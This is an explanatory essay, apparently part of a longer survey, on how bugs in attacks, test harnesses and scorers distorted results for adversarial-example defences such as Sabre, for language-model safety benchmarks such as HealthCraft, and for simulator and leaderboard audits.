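Here *f* is the model, *x_i* is one of *N* images, *y_i* is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the limit on the change to each pixel. An image counts as 1 if no permitted change fools the model, and as 0 otherwise.

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is only an upper bound on robustness, since a defence that scores 90 per cent against one attack may score 0 against a better one.

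### Why a broken gradient looks like a strong defence

Most attacks follow the model's gradient, which indicates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the model's error. The attack changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times. This is far more efficient than guessing, but it depends on the gradient being correct.

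Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how the gradient can fail to guide an attack. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change from 0.66 to 0.67 produces the same row, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose a change. A slightly larger change would alter the row and might fool the model, but the gradient gives no indication of this.

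Researchers call this gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) contrasts a truly robust model, in which an attacker has to change the image more before the answer changes, with a masked model, in which only the direction of the gradient has changed. Masking does not require an obvious break like the one in thermometer encoding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models in which every step has a gradient.

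*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way to test defences whose gradients are missing. The evaluator runs the defence as normal but, when calculating the gradient, replaces the step that lacks one with a simpler step, often one that leaves the image unchanged. This works if the real step changes the image very little. If the two steps differ a lot, the substitute gradient can steer the attack in the wrong direction and work worse than the real one.

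### Impossible results in the Sabre paper

Diallo and Patras (2024) presented Sabre as a defence that works even when the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. It filters the frequencies in an input and then reconstructs the input with a neural network, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. One of their figures shows more than 60 per cent accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can change each pixel by 0.5.

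Every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey rectangle. Whatever the defence, the model then has to guess among ten digits, which gives it an accuracy of about 10 per cent. As Carlini points out, a higher figure can only come from a mistake in the evaluation.

A second warning sign appears in another figure, where Sabre is 83 per cent accurate on unaltered inputs and 94 per cent accurate under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence removes noise, which improves accuracy. But an attacker can always leave the input unaltered, which would have lowered the accuracy to 83 per cent, so the attacks in the paper were less effective than doing nothing.

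A reviewer could have spotted both problems without opening the code. Reviewers at the same conference had missed a similar problem in 2023, in an accepted paper that reported results for pixel changes of up to 2.5 on a scale that stops at 1.

### One line of code, then two more

The cause was one line in the program that tested Sabre. It applied the substitute-gradient technique to Sabre's filtering step, so the attack followed a misleading gradient even though a usable one was available. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini reports that removing the substitute reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0 per cent.

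This evidence is unusually clean because the line affects only how the attack calculates its gradient, so the defence was the same before and after the correction. The retests of Safety Gym and Meta-World changed several things at once, which left room for argument about the cause. Anyone can also check a successful attack by running the defence on the altered images it produces.

Diallo and Patras responded that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new version with an added step that rounds pixel values. The paper had not described this step. They considered the omission acceptable because the step was not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that if the defence fails without the step, the paper should have described it, and if the step is unnecessary, adding it can't make the defence work. His objection seems right,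 at least for a reader who wants to know whether the published method works.

The new version's test code had the opposite fault. Rounding, like thermometer encoding, gives an attack no useful gradient, and the code lacked the substitute gradient it needed. Carlini changed one line and broke the defence again.

The rounding may also have worked better on MNIST than on other data. The code Carlini prints sets the number of decimal places from `eps`, the usual name for the limit on pixel changes. When `eps` is 0.3, it rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, which would undo any permitted change to a fully black or white pixel, as most MNIST pixels are. When `eps` is 8/255, it rounds to one decimal place, and a small change can push a pixel across a rounding boundary. Diallo and Patras told Carlini that the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10.

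Carlini emailed Diallo and Patras six times over six weeks to ask for that adjustment, then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but received neither code nor a description. He published his criticism on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. About three weeks later, Diallo and Patras supplied a third version with much larger changes, again undocumented in the Sabre paper. Carlini broke it by disabling one line. He last revised his own paper on the case on 1 July 2024.

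The published paper's claim no longer stands. Later versions of Sabre also failed, but they were different defences under the same name, much as "Ant-v2" came to refer to two different tasks.

### What the conference did

The conference kept Sabre on its programme, with a talk on the second day, and the paper is on pages 2901 to 2919 of the proceedings. The entry for Diallo and Patras in dblp, a computer science bibliography, shows no withdrawal or correction, and no retraction appears to have followed. Carlini's refutation is a separate document, so readers of the proceedings would have to look for it. Researchers have since proposed a conference track for refutations.

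The original claim is still spreading. One website listing Diallo and Patras's talk includes an AI-written review that calls Sabre "a genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" and does not mention that anyone broke it.

### Whom the error favours

The missing contact forces in Ant affected every method trained on that version, and no method's developers stood to gain from them in particular. A faulty attack affects only the defence under test, and as long as the attack respects the limit on pixel changes, the fault can raise the defence's score but not lower it.

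Ordinary debugging probably makes this worse. A researcher has more reason to search the code for a mistake when a new defence scores 0 per cent than when it scores 94 per cent, and so is more likely to fix bugs that lower the score than bugs that raise it.

A fair test therefore needs someone who is trying to make the defence fail. An attack is called adaptive if the attacker designs it after studying the finished defence. Developers can run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but two large re-evaluations found that they often did this badly.

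### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. They chose those that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and left out two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on broken gradients. The team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part.

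The two defences that held both used adversarial training, which means training a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. The better known one kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit on perturbation size. The other's reported accuracy was only 16 per cent at half that limit, and the researchers could not reduce it either.

They also listed signs of gradient masking that a reader can check for in a paper's own results. One is that an attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails. Another is that an attack with many steps does no better than one with a single step. Sabre's impossible result at 0.5 is close to the first sign, which had been in print for six years.

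By 2020 nearly all new defences were published with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Before publication they sent their findings to the developers, who accepted in all but one case that the attacks worked. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in general.

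The results for three defences from the two studies test the common claim that a new component makes adversarial training stronger. All the figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| Defence added to adversarial training | Original attack | New attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
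| ME-Net (deletes pixels and reconstructs the image) | 50% | 32% | over 40% |

Mixup inference had almost no effect, and the other two defences made the model weaker. Their models had been trained against the same weak attacks used to test them, so they never learned to resist stronger ones.

Most of these failures came from poorly chosen attacks rather than coding mistakes like the one in Sabre. One defence used a separate detector for each class of image, and its developers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the incorrect classes when it needed to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold because its developers "seemed to have done everything right". A better-aimed attack cut its accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent.

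### When the attacker's code is wrong

Evaluators who set out to break a defence have the opposite incentive, and their mistakes can make the defence look weaker than it is. The 2018 study reported that it had completely broken six defences, including Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), which switches off parts of a neural network at random. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the study had tested a faulty re-implementation of SAP.

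SAP is meant to average its answers over many runs, but Carlini's re-implementation left out that step. To keep the model accurate on normal images, Carlini then had to double a setting that controls how much of the network stays on, which weakened the defence. The 2018 attack failed against a correct version of SAP, which kept its claimed accuracy. A modified attack then reduced that accuracy to 0.1 per cent, so the conclusion that SAP does not work still held, although the evidence first offered for it was invalid.

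A more recent case concerns the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines a model's predictions for an image at several resolutions. In the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported breaking it with a multi-stage attack. Each stage applied the limit on changes to the image relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found that the total change had reached up to 20 times the limit.

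Stanislav Fort had co-designed the defence, and Guneet Dhillon, first author of the erratum, had co-designed SAP. In both cases someone with a stake in the defence helped find the error that made it look weak, which is a good reason to publish attack code as well as defence code.

Zhang and colleagues corrected their paper and repeated the tests within the proper limit. Accuracy fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These results overturn the claim of high robustness, though Fort is right that some robustness remains.

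### Current practice

The 62 per cent figure came from AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks that many researchers run on new defences. AutoAttack is a useful first check, but its result here was more than 50 percentage points too high. Zhang and colleagues did better using only known techniques, which they adapted to this defence.

They also ran a test that would have exposed the problem in advance. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should find nearly all of them, but this one found 60 per cent. To catch errors that would overstate the attack's success, their corrected attack saves its altered images to disk, and a separate program runs them against the original defence and data.

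The older checks still catch faults. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on vote counting, includes tests in which the attacker may change every pixel completely. Accuracy should then be zero, but one model still scored 16 per cent against a standard attack. The researchers took this as a sign of gradient masking and worked on a stronger attack, instead of treating the score as evidence of robustness.

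## Test-harness bugs in safety evaluations of language models

A language model that works as an agent can only act through the harness, the code that runs its tools and scores the result. A bug in the harness can make a model lose points for something it did correctly. It can also lower one model's score much more than another's, because models react differently to a misleading instruction or a failed request.

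### A simulated emergency department

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model treats patients in a simulated emergency department. The model has 24 tools for jobs such as looking up records, ordering tests and drugs, and transferring patients to other hospitals. The 195 tasks come with 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, about 12 per task. Of these criteria, 515 are safety-critical, such as not ordering a blood thinner for a patient who may have a torn aorta.

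The reward for one run is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run fails any safety-critical criterion} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A run passes only if it meets every criterion, so a run that meets 10 of 11 fails. Its reward is 0.91 if the missed criterion is ordinary and 0 if it is safety-critical.

Safety Gym allows an agent a limited number of unsafe steps, while HealthCraft allows none. Zero tolerance suits emergency medicine but makes the scores very sensitive to bugs. If a bug makes one safety-critical criterion impossible to meet, every model gets zero on that task in every run.

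### Six bugs, and how two of them change a verdict

Dent developed the benchmark through a series of pilots and had already circulated results from the seventh, v7, when the eighth replaced them. The paper lists six bugs that Dent fixed along the way:

- The scorer ignored some of the conditions in a criterion when it read the details of a tool call.
- The tool descriptions that the model saw did not match the rules that the server enforced, so the server rejected calls that looked correct.
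- Some patient records lacked links to requested services, which certain criteria needed.
- In some tasks the harness added the policy instructions to the prompt twice, and this pushed clinical information out of the available space.
- When the full library of 370 medical conditions was unavailable, the program switched to a set of five without a warning.
- The transfer tool marked a transfer as complete before it recorded the exchange with the receiving hospital.

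The transfer bug can fail a model that acted correctly. Suppose a safety-critical criterion requires the receiving hospital to accept a patient before the transfer. The model follows this order, but the tool logs the transfer as complete before it logs the acceptance. The scorer therefore fails the criterion and sets the reward for the whole run to zero.

The scorer bug can cause both false passes and false failures. In an invented example, the criterion is "ordered an urgent CT scan of the chest". If the scorer ignores "urgent" and checks only for a chest scan, it wrongly counts a routine scan as a success. If the criterion is a prohibition, such as "did not order a full dose of heparin", a scorer that ignores "full dose" wrongly counts a small, appropriate dose as a violation.

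Re-scoring suggests that the bug usually caused the scorer to mark criteria as satisfied when they were not, although Dent describes it as making some safety-critical criteria impossible to satisfy. When Dent ran the corrected scorer on the saved v7 runs, 611 verdicts changed. Of these, 602 went from satisfied to unsatisfied because the scorer now enforced every condition. The other nine went from unsatisfied to satisfied after a separate fix to how the scorer read criteria with several clauses.

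If v7 had as many tasks and runs as v8, the two models' results contain about 13,500 verdicts, and the 611 that flipped are 4.5 per cent of them. But a scoring model decides 63.5 per cent of the criteria, and code decides the rest. About 12 per cent of the verdicts that code decides would have flipped.

### Why GPT-5.4 lost more than Claude

Dent tested two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with three runs of each task.

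| | v7 (before the last fixes) | v8 (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, mean reward | 0.730 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4, mean reward | 0.264 | 0.546 |
| Claude's lead | 0.466 | 0.088 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, runs passed | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.4, runs passed | 4.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude's lead | 22.2 points | 12.2 points |

GPT-5.4's mean reward more than doubled, and Claude's fell by 13 per cent. According to Dent, the tool faults mainly hurt GPT-5.4 because it used parameter names exactly as the tool descriptions gave them, while Claude adapted when it got an error message.

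Suppose a description specifies a field called `patient`, but the server accepts only `patient_id` (both names are invented). Both models send `patient` and get an error. Claude reads the error, changes the name and places the order. GPT-5.4 keeps to the description, so the order never reaches the log and the scorer counts it as missing.

Some details in the paper fit this explanation. In v8, Claude's runs had a median length of about 49 turns and GPT-5.4's about eight, so GPT-5.4 had far fewer turns in which to recover from an error. In one GPT-5.4 run, 12 of the 13 tool errors came from missing required information, and the model never produced a valid version of the order. A direct test would compare each model's failed calls before and after the fixes, but the paper doesn't report those counts.

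The explanation also fits some bugs better than others. Dent attributes GPT-5.4's low v7 scores to three tool faults, two of them in the transfer tool, although the list of six has only one transfer bug. That bug put events in the wrong order inside the tool and presumably returned no error message, so learning from error messages would not have helped Claude avoid it.

Recovering from a bad error is a useful skill that a benchmark could reasonably test. But HealthCraft's documentation did not say it was testing whether models can work around wrong tool descriptions, so part of Claude's lead in v7 came from a skill nobody had set out to measure.

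Claude's mean reward fell by 0.096, but it passed only about 12 fewer runs out of 585, which could easily be chance. The safety rule may explain why the reward fell without a clear drop in the pass rate. In v8, Claude's runs without a safety violation earned about 0.87 on average. If the stricter scorer found a violation in a run that had already missed an ordinary criterion, the reward would drop from around 0.87 to 0 while the pass rate stayed the same. About 11 per cent of runs would have to change in this way to produce the whole fall in mean reward.

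### The claimed re-ordering

Claude leads on both measures before and after the fixes, and only the size of its lead changes. These figures do not support Dent's claim that the fixes coincided with a "qualitative re-ordering" of which model "looks stronger".

GPT-5.4 might have been ahead in an earlier pilot. Dent plots both models' scores for pilots v3 to v8, but the text does not name any pilot in which GPT-5.4 led, and it discusses the re-ordering using only the v7 and v8 figures. GPT-5.4 did lead in a later trial of ten extra tasks that reward restraint, such as not ordering a head scan for a minor head injury. It passed 16 of 30 runs, against 15 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. That difference is too small to be meaningful, and the bugs did not cause it.

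The correction did not change the ranking. Claude's lead in the v8 pass rate is too large to be chance, since the margins of error (21.5 to 28.4 per cent for Claude and 10.2 to 15.6 for GPT-5.4) do not come close to overlapping. But the correction did invalidate any conclusion from v7 about how far ahead Claude was. A hospital comparing the two models would have seen Claude pass nearly six times as many runs as GPT-5.4 on v7, and twice as many on v8.

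The comparison most relevant to safety is less certain. Claude broke at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5 per cent of its v8 runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 34.0 per cent. The margins of error overlap slightly, and they are probably too narrow because their calculation treats three runs of the same task as independent.

Dent could easily have released only the v8 numbers and deserves credit for publishing the v7 numbers beside them. The episode is good evidence that harness bugs can distort a comparison, although the ranking did not reverse in this case.

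### Fixes tested together, and a bug left behind

Nobody knows how much each fix contributed. Dent did not test them separately, arguing that rebuilding v7 to switch each bug on and off might introduce new errors. The paper also describes the change from v7 to v8 as the joint effect of six simultaneous fixes, but according to an appendix, the fixes were spread over v6, v7 and v8. If the appendix is right, some of the bugs were already fixed by v7, and comparing v7 with v8 measures only the effect of fixing the rest.

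A partial answer would have taken little extra work, because Dent had already re-scored the v7 runs, which changes the scorer but not the models' actions. Each model's mean reward after that re-scoring would separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of the tools, but the paper gives only the number of flipped verdicts. It also reports that re-scoring the v8 runs with the v8 scorer flipped no verdicts, which confirms that the code gives consistent results but doesn't show that they are correct.

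At least one simulator bug remained in v8. The simulator could not carry out orders for blood products and returned an error even for correct ones. Dent says the scoring model rightly gave credit for such attempts, but it did not always do so. In a later audit of 264 verdicts, Dent found five in which the scoring model marked a criterion as failed although only a simulator error had stopped the tested model from meeting it. One of the five criteria was safety-critical, and failing even one of these is enough to reduce a run's reward to zero.

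Dent's audit code had to distinguish harness faults from model mistakes. Its first version excused any order that ended in an error, which gave GPT-5.4 credit in two runs of one task. Only one of those runs had hit the simulator bug. In the other, the model had repeatedly left out required information. Dent then narrowed the rule to errors that only the simulator can cause and required a written reason for every criterion that uses it.

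### Auditing the judge

Like the toxicity and truthfulness benchmarks, HealthCraft relies on scoring models that outside companies host and can withdraw. GPT-5.4 graded Claude's runs and Claude graded GPT-5.4's, which avoids the bias of a model grading itself. But the two models in the ranking therefore had different judges, so if one judge is more lenient, the model it grades gains an advantage.

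Dent checked the judges by rewriting 44 of their criteria as code that searches the log for a particular action. Across three runs by each model, the code and the judges disagreed on 63 of 264 verdicts.

| Dent's explanation | Disagreements | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed an action that is not in the log | 46 | 5 |
| Simulator error blocked the action | 5 | 1 |
| Different terms for the same type of drug | 5 | 0 |
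| Model tried but did not finish, and the judge gave credit | 4 | 0 |
| Code looked for the wrong action | 2 | 0 |
| Criterion too complex for the code | 1 | 0 |

About 210 of the judges' 264 verdicts were passes. If Dent's labels are right, roughly 22 per cent of those passes were for something the model had not done. Such errors make both models look better, so v8's pass rates are then more likely to be too high than too low. They would affect the ranking only if one judge made more of them. The paper does not break the 46 errors down by model.

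The figure of 46 may be too high. The program that assigned the labels counted a case as the judge's error whenever the judge had passed a criterion and the log contained no successful matching action. It applied this test before checking whether the model had tried and failed, or whether the code and the record used different drug names, so the 46 may include some of those cases. Dent is also cautious about the result, and would let the code replace the judge in the reward only for the ten criteria on which they always agreed. Physicians must review another 26 first.

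In a separate check that did not depend on these labels, Dent had the judge grade 100 criteria three times each, and its verdicts agreed 77 per cent of the time. A pass requires a favourable verdict on every criterion, and a judge decides about seven criteria in an average task, so running the judge again could change many individual passes and failures.

### The letter I

A harness can also misread a correct answer. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) is a researcher's account of a study of whether scaffolding changes safety scores, with 62,808 runs of six language models on four safety benchmarks. Scaffolding is the code that developers put around a model, for instance to split a task into parts or have a second copy of the model review the answer.

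In a joint exercise, government AI testing bodies in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same model the same mathematics benchmark, with the same style of prompt, and got different results. They traced this to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how long they allowed its output to be.

The researcher's own extraction error arose in a small side test of three ready-made scaffolds: CrewAI, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. One set of questions asked for facts about AI, and the model had to choose A or B. These questions served as a control to show whether a scaffold damages performance in general, and do not measure safety.

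If the scoring code did not find an answer in the expected form, it searched for any capital letter standing alone, using the pattern `\b([A-Z])\b`. This works when the response is just "B", but when a response began with "I can determine that", the pattern matched the pronoun "I". Because "I" was not one of the options, the code marked the answer wrong regardless of which option the model then chose.

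Responses through CrewAI were typically a single character, while those through the Agents SDK averaged 765 characters. The fault therefore penalized the Agents SDK for encouraging full sentences, and the two scaffolds appeared to be 48 percentage points apart. The gap shrank to 15 points after the researcher restricted the pattern to the letters A to E, and the researcher attributed the rest to remaining differences in response formatting. The original pattern had caused errors of 32 to 41 points, enough to distort the ranking of the scaffolds on these questions. The corrected pattern would still count a sentence that starts with the word "A" as an answer of A.

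*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a bug that the researcher found only by reading the raw responses next to their scores, which looked normal. As a statistical safeguard, the researcher repeated the analysis under hundreds of combinations of reasonable choices, but this did not reveal the bug, which was in the step that turns responses into scores.

The main results were unaffected because they came from older code that accepted a letter only if it was one of the options for that question. The researcher wrote the scorer for the side test later, under more time pressure, and left out this check.

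The same side test had a second bug. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, asks questions such as which of two people did something, and the right answer is often that there is not enough information. The new code sent the questions without the list of options, so no model ever picked "unknown", and for a while the ready-made scaffolds seemed to make models dramatically more biased. Like the previous false result, this one had a believable explanation, and the researcher found the cause by reading exactly what the models had received.

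### Parsing rules that favour some models

The scaffolds caused the difference in response style in the side test, but models differ in style too. Meta's Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before it chooses one. The main study's code took the last valid answer in each response, and with this rule Llama 4 scored 93.0 per cent on a set of BBQ questions, compared with 76.7 per cent without it. The rule made no material difference to the other five models, whose scores ranged from 88.7 to 96.3 per cent, so using it moved Llama 4 from last place to third.

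The way unreadable answers are scored can also change a conclusion. With a scaffold that lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, 3.4 per cent of the multiple-choice answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro were unreadable, compared with 1.0 per cent without the scaffold. The scaffold lowered Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are left out. Both conventions are defensible, and readers of a paper that reports only one cannot tell that the direction of the effect depends on that choice.

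Keyword matching can cause larger errors. An early version of the study searched for typical phrases to detect refusals. The researcher later replaced this method with a scoring model, as the original plan had specified. The rate at which parts of a divided-up task apparently leaked harmful information then fell from 39.3 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Models often refuse with a long explanation, which the keyword method wrongly counted as partial compliance.

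One fault did reach the published results. The February account ranks Gemini last, at 6.0 per cent, for resisting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The researcher later found that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced all 2,000 of those responses, and removed them from the study. Gemini 3 Pro's place in the ranking is therefore unknown.

The removal also affected a broader claim. The February account reports that all three scaffolds improved resistance to sycophancy, by 2.1 to 2.5 points on average. In the revised results, only the scaffold with a reviewing model has a significant effect, of 2.1 points, and the effects of the other two are close to zero. The account's more striking finding, that dividing up the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, did not change, because it did not depend on the Gemini responses.

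## How often conclusions survive: the cases compared and the wider surveys

The six cases ended differently. The last column of the table gives a verdict on the main claims in each one.

| Case | Defect | Who found it, and when | What moved | Repeated without the defect? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid | Contact forces read as zero | A user, in 2019, the year after the engine changed | The agent's inputs and its reward | No | Never retested |
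| Meta-World | New rewards under old benchmark names | Users, in 2021; researchers measured the effect in 2025, four years after the change | MOORE's 16.9-point lead disappeared | Yes, with new implementations | MOORE's lead on MT10 overturned |
| Safety Gym | Abandoned library and some minor bugs | Its successor's developers, in 2023, four years after release | Probably none of the 2019 scores | Partly | CPO's breaches of the cost limit survived for two of three robots; claims for Lagrangian methods weakened |
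| Perspective and TruthfulQA | Scoring models changed or withdrawn | Outside researchers, in 2023, about three years after the first toxicity scores | 24 of 37 models changed rank in HELM | Toxicity yes, from saved outputs; GPT-judge results mostly no | HELM's least toxic models survived; UDDIA's claim weakened; most GPT-judge results never retested |
| Sabre | Attack followed a misleading gradient | Nicholas Carlini, shortly before the conference | Accuracy under attack fell to 0 | Yes | Overturned |
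| HealthCraft | Six bugs in the tools, scorer and data | Its developer, during pilots | Claude's lead in mean reward fell from 0.466 to 0.088 | Yes | Order of the models survived; size of the lead did not |

With most of these faults, the programs still ran to the end and returned believable numbers, so users had little reason to look further. Safety Gym's old library and TruthfulQA's judge failed openly instead, which made old results harder to check but didn't create false new ones.

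The faults differed in which systems they affected and how they changed scores. Every method trained on Ant with the newer engine lost the same contact readings, while Sabre's bug affected a single defence and HealthCraft's tool faults lowered GPT-5.4's score far more than Claude's. Sabre's bug made the defence look stronger, and HealthCraft's bugs raised some scores and lowered others. Anyone with the code could correct Sabre's test or restore Ant's contact forces, but only Google can run an old version of Perspective.

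### Why six cases give no survival rate

Counting the verdicts in the table would not show how often conclusions survive. A case becomes known because somebody noticed a change and wrote about it, and a reversed ranking makes a more interesting paper than one that held. This makes conclusions look more fragile than they are. Undiscovered faults make them look more reliable, since a wrong conclusion that nobody has questioned is still assumed to be sound.

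Many claims, including the Ant and Humanoid comparisons, also have no result to count.

The survival rate would also depend on whether one counts papers or claims. On MT10, MOORE's lead over Soft Modularization disappeared but its lead over PaCo held, so the paper could count as one failure, or its two claims as one success and one failure.

To estimate how often conclusions survive the removal of a defect, researchers must choose a sample before they know the results. Several studies have such a sample, but none measures exactly this rate.

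### An audit of 350 pairs of simulator releases

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, looked for changes in simulators without starting from a known fault. They installed past releases of Gym, Gymnasium and MuJoCo's Python library separately, started each simulation in the same state, applied the same actions and compared the outputs. Across 350 pairs of releases in eleven environments, they found no evidence that the simulated physics had changed.

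Of these pairs, 275 involved five "classic control" tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the results were identical to the last bit. The other 75 used six MuJoCo environments. In four of these, the largest difference was 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, about what would be expected from a new build of MuJoCo that did its arithmetic in a different order.

Thirteen pairs did end up far apart, all involving InvertedDoublePendulum, in which a cart balances two linked poles. The members of each pair differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, but the system is chaotic, and in one pair the gap grew tenfold about every 32 steps. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore attributed the difference to rounding.

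They also checked that their method could detect a real change. They raised the mass of one link in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, from 1 to 1.3, and the comparison detected the change immediately.

The count of 350 pairs overstates the size of the audit because the pairs overlap. If release A matches B and B matches C, A must match C. For each classic-control task, ten comparisons between successive releases would have established the same result as all 55 pairs. Counted this way, the audit contains 77 separate comparisons.

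The result is compatible with the known faults because the audit did not cover them. It compared no pairs of releases for Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d or Pusher, and its oldest MuJoCo release was 2.3.7, whereas the contact readings had disappeared in 2.0. It compared each task only with the same version of that task, so it would not count the repairs made between versions 4 and 5. It reports differences in the simulated motion and the agent's observations, so it could also miss a replaced reward function like Meta-World's.

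The audit found one inconsistency, in Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. After each physics step, Gymnasium reads the joint angles from the new state but the fingertip's position from a slightly earlier point in the calculation. The reported position differs from the one the joint angles imply by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is far too little to affect scores, and one extra function call removes the error.

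Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found this inconsistency by checking whether the angles and the fingertip's position fitted together geometrically. Comparing releases could not have revealed it, because it is in every release they tested. Such a comparison could also miss a more serious fault that had been there from the start.

The audit is good evidence that recent releases have kept the physics of a few simple tasks stable, but weak evidence that the same is true of safety benchmarks such as Safety Gym, whose robots have to avoid hitting things.

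### Leaderboards without the faulty tasks

A second large audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged a major problem, such as a wrong reference answer or a test that rejects correct solutions, in 25.7 per cent of the tasks.

To see how much the flagged tasks affected results, the researchers removed them from public leaderboards and recalculated the scores. They published detailed rankings for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench 2, in which they complete jobs on the command line. Both benchmarks measure capability, not safety. For these rankings, the auditing agent also read records of earlier attempts at the tasks.

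| Effect on the new top 15 | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score gain, all flagged tasks removed | 10.7 to 13.2 points | 5.7 to 14.8 points |
| Score gain, only major flags removed | 4.1 to 5.3 points | 3.1 to 9.3 points |
| Largest change in rank, all flagged tasks removed | 8 places | 7 places |
| Largest change in rank, only major flags removed | 4 places | 5 places |

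First place did not change in any of these rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three stayed the same under both rules. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing only the tasks with major flags left the top three unchanged, but removing every flagged task moved one system from seventh to second and another from second to fifth.

Lower in the table, large changes in rank reflect small differences in score. After the stricter filtering of SWE-bench Verified, only 0.8 points separate 4th place from 15th. In the original table, one system that then fell eight places was 2 points ahead of another that rose eight. As in HELM's toxicity ranking, many systems scored too closely for their order to mean much even before the filtering.

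Removing any set of tasks that models usually fail will raise the average score, whether the tasks are broken or only difficult, so the higher scores do not prove that the flagged tasks were faulty. Wang and colleagues considered this objection and found that the flags were not concentrated among failed tasks. Human reviewers also checked 25 of the major problems flagged on SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 23. A further test would be to remove unflagged tasks of the same difficulty and see whether the ranking changed as much.

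Removing a faulty task also doesn't show how models would have scored if it had been repaired. A model that failed because of a bad test might fail the corrected version too.

In the audit, 42.2 per cent of the 3,900 safety and alignment tasks had major flags, the highest share among the nine fields. About half of the problems in this field concerned how answers were graded. People manually checked 56 major flags from the basic audit, which did not use records of earlier attempts, and fully confirmed 73 per cent of them. But none of the 12 benchmarks in that check was a safety benchmark, so nobody has confirmed the 42.2 per cent figure.

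No one has recalculated safety leaderboards in this way either. Doing so requires each model's result on every task, which Wang and colleagues had for only five benchmarks, none of them about safety.

### How many papers can other people reproduce?

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the best-known attempt to measure reproducibility in machine learning. Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded for 162 of them, or 63.5 per cent.

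A paper counted as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75 per cent of its claims. If the paper ranked a method against others, at least 90 per cent of the rankings had to match. When neither test worked, results within 10 per cent of the published numbers were enough. These criteria are fairly well suited to measuring how often conclusions survive, because they allow the numbers to change as long as most conclusions hold.

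The other 93 papers were not necessarily wrong, because a re-implementation can fail for other reasons. Raff chose papers out of personal interest, so they do not represent the whole field. The study also re-implemented methods, not benchmarks, so a faulty benchmark could have misled both the original researchers and Raff.

In a smaller study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They could not obtain the data or hardware for eight. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and reproduced 11 at least in part. They count six of these as full successes in their summary but mark only one that way in their results table, so the combined figure of 11 is safer to use.

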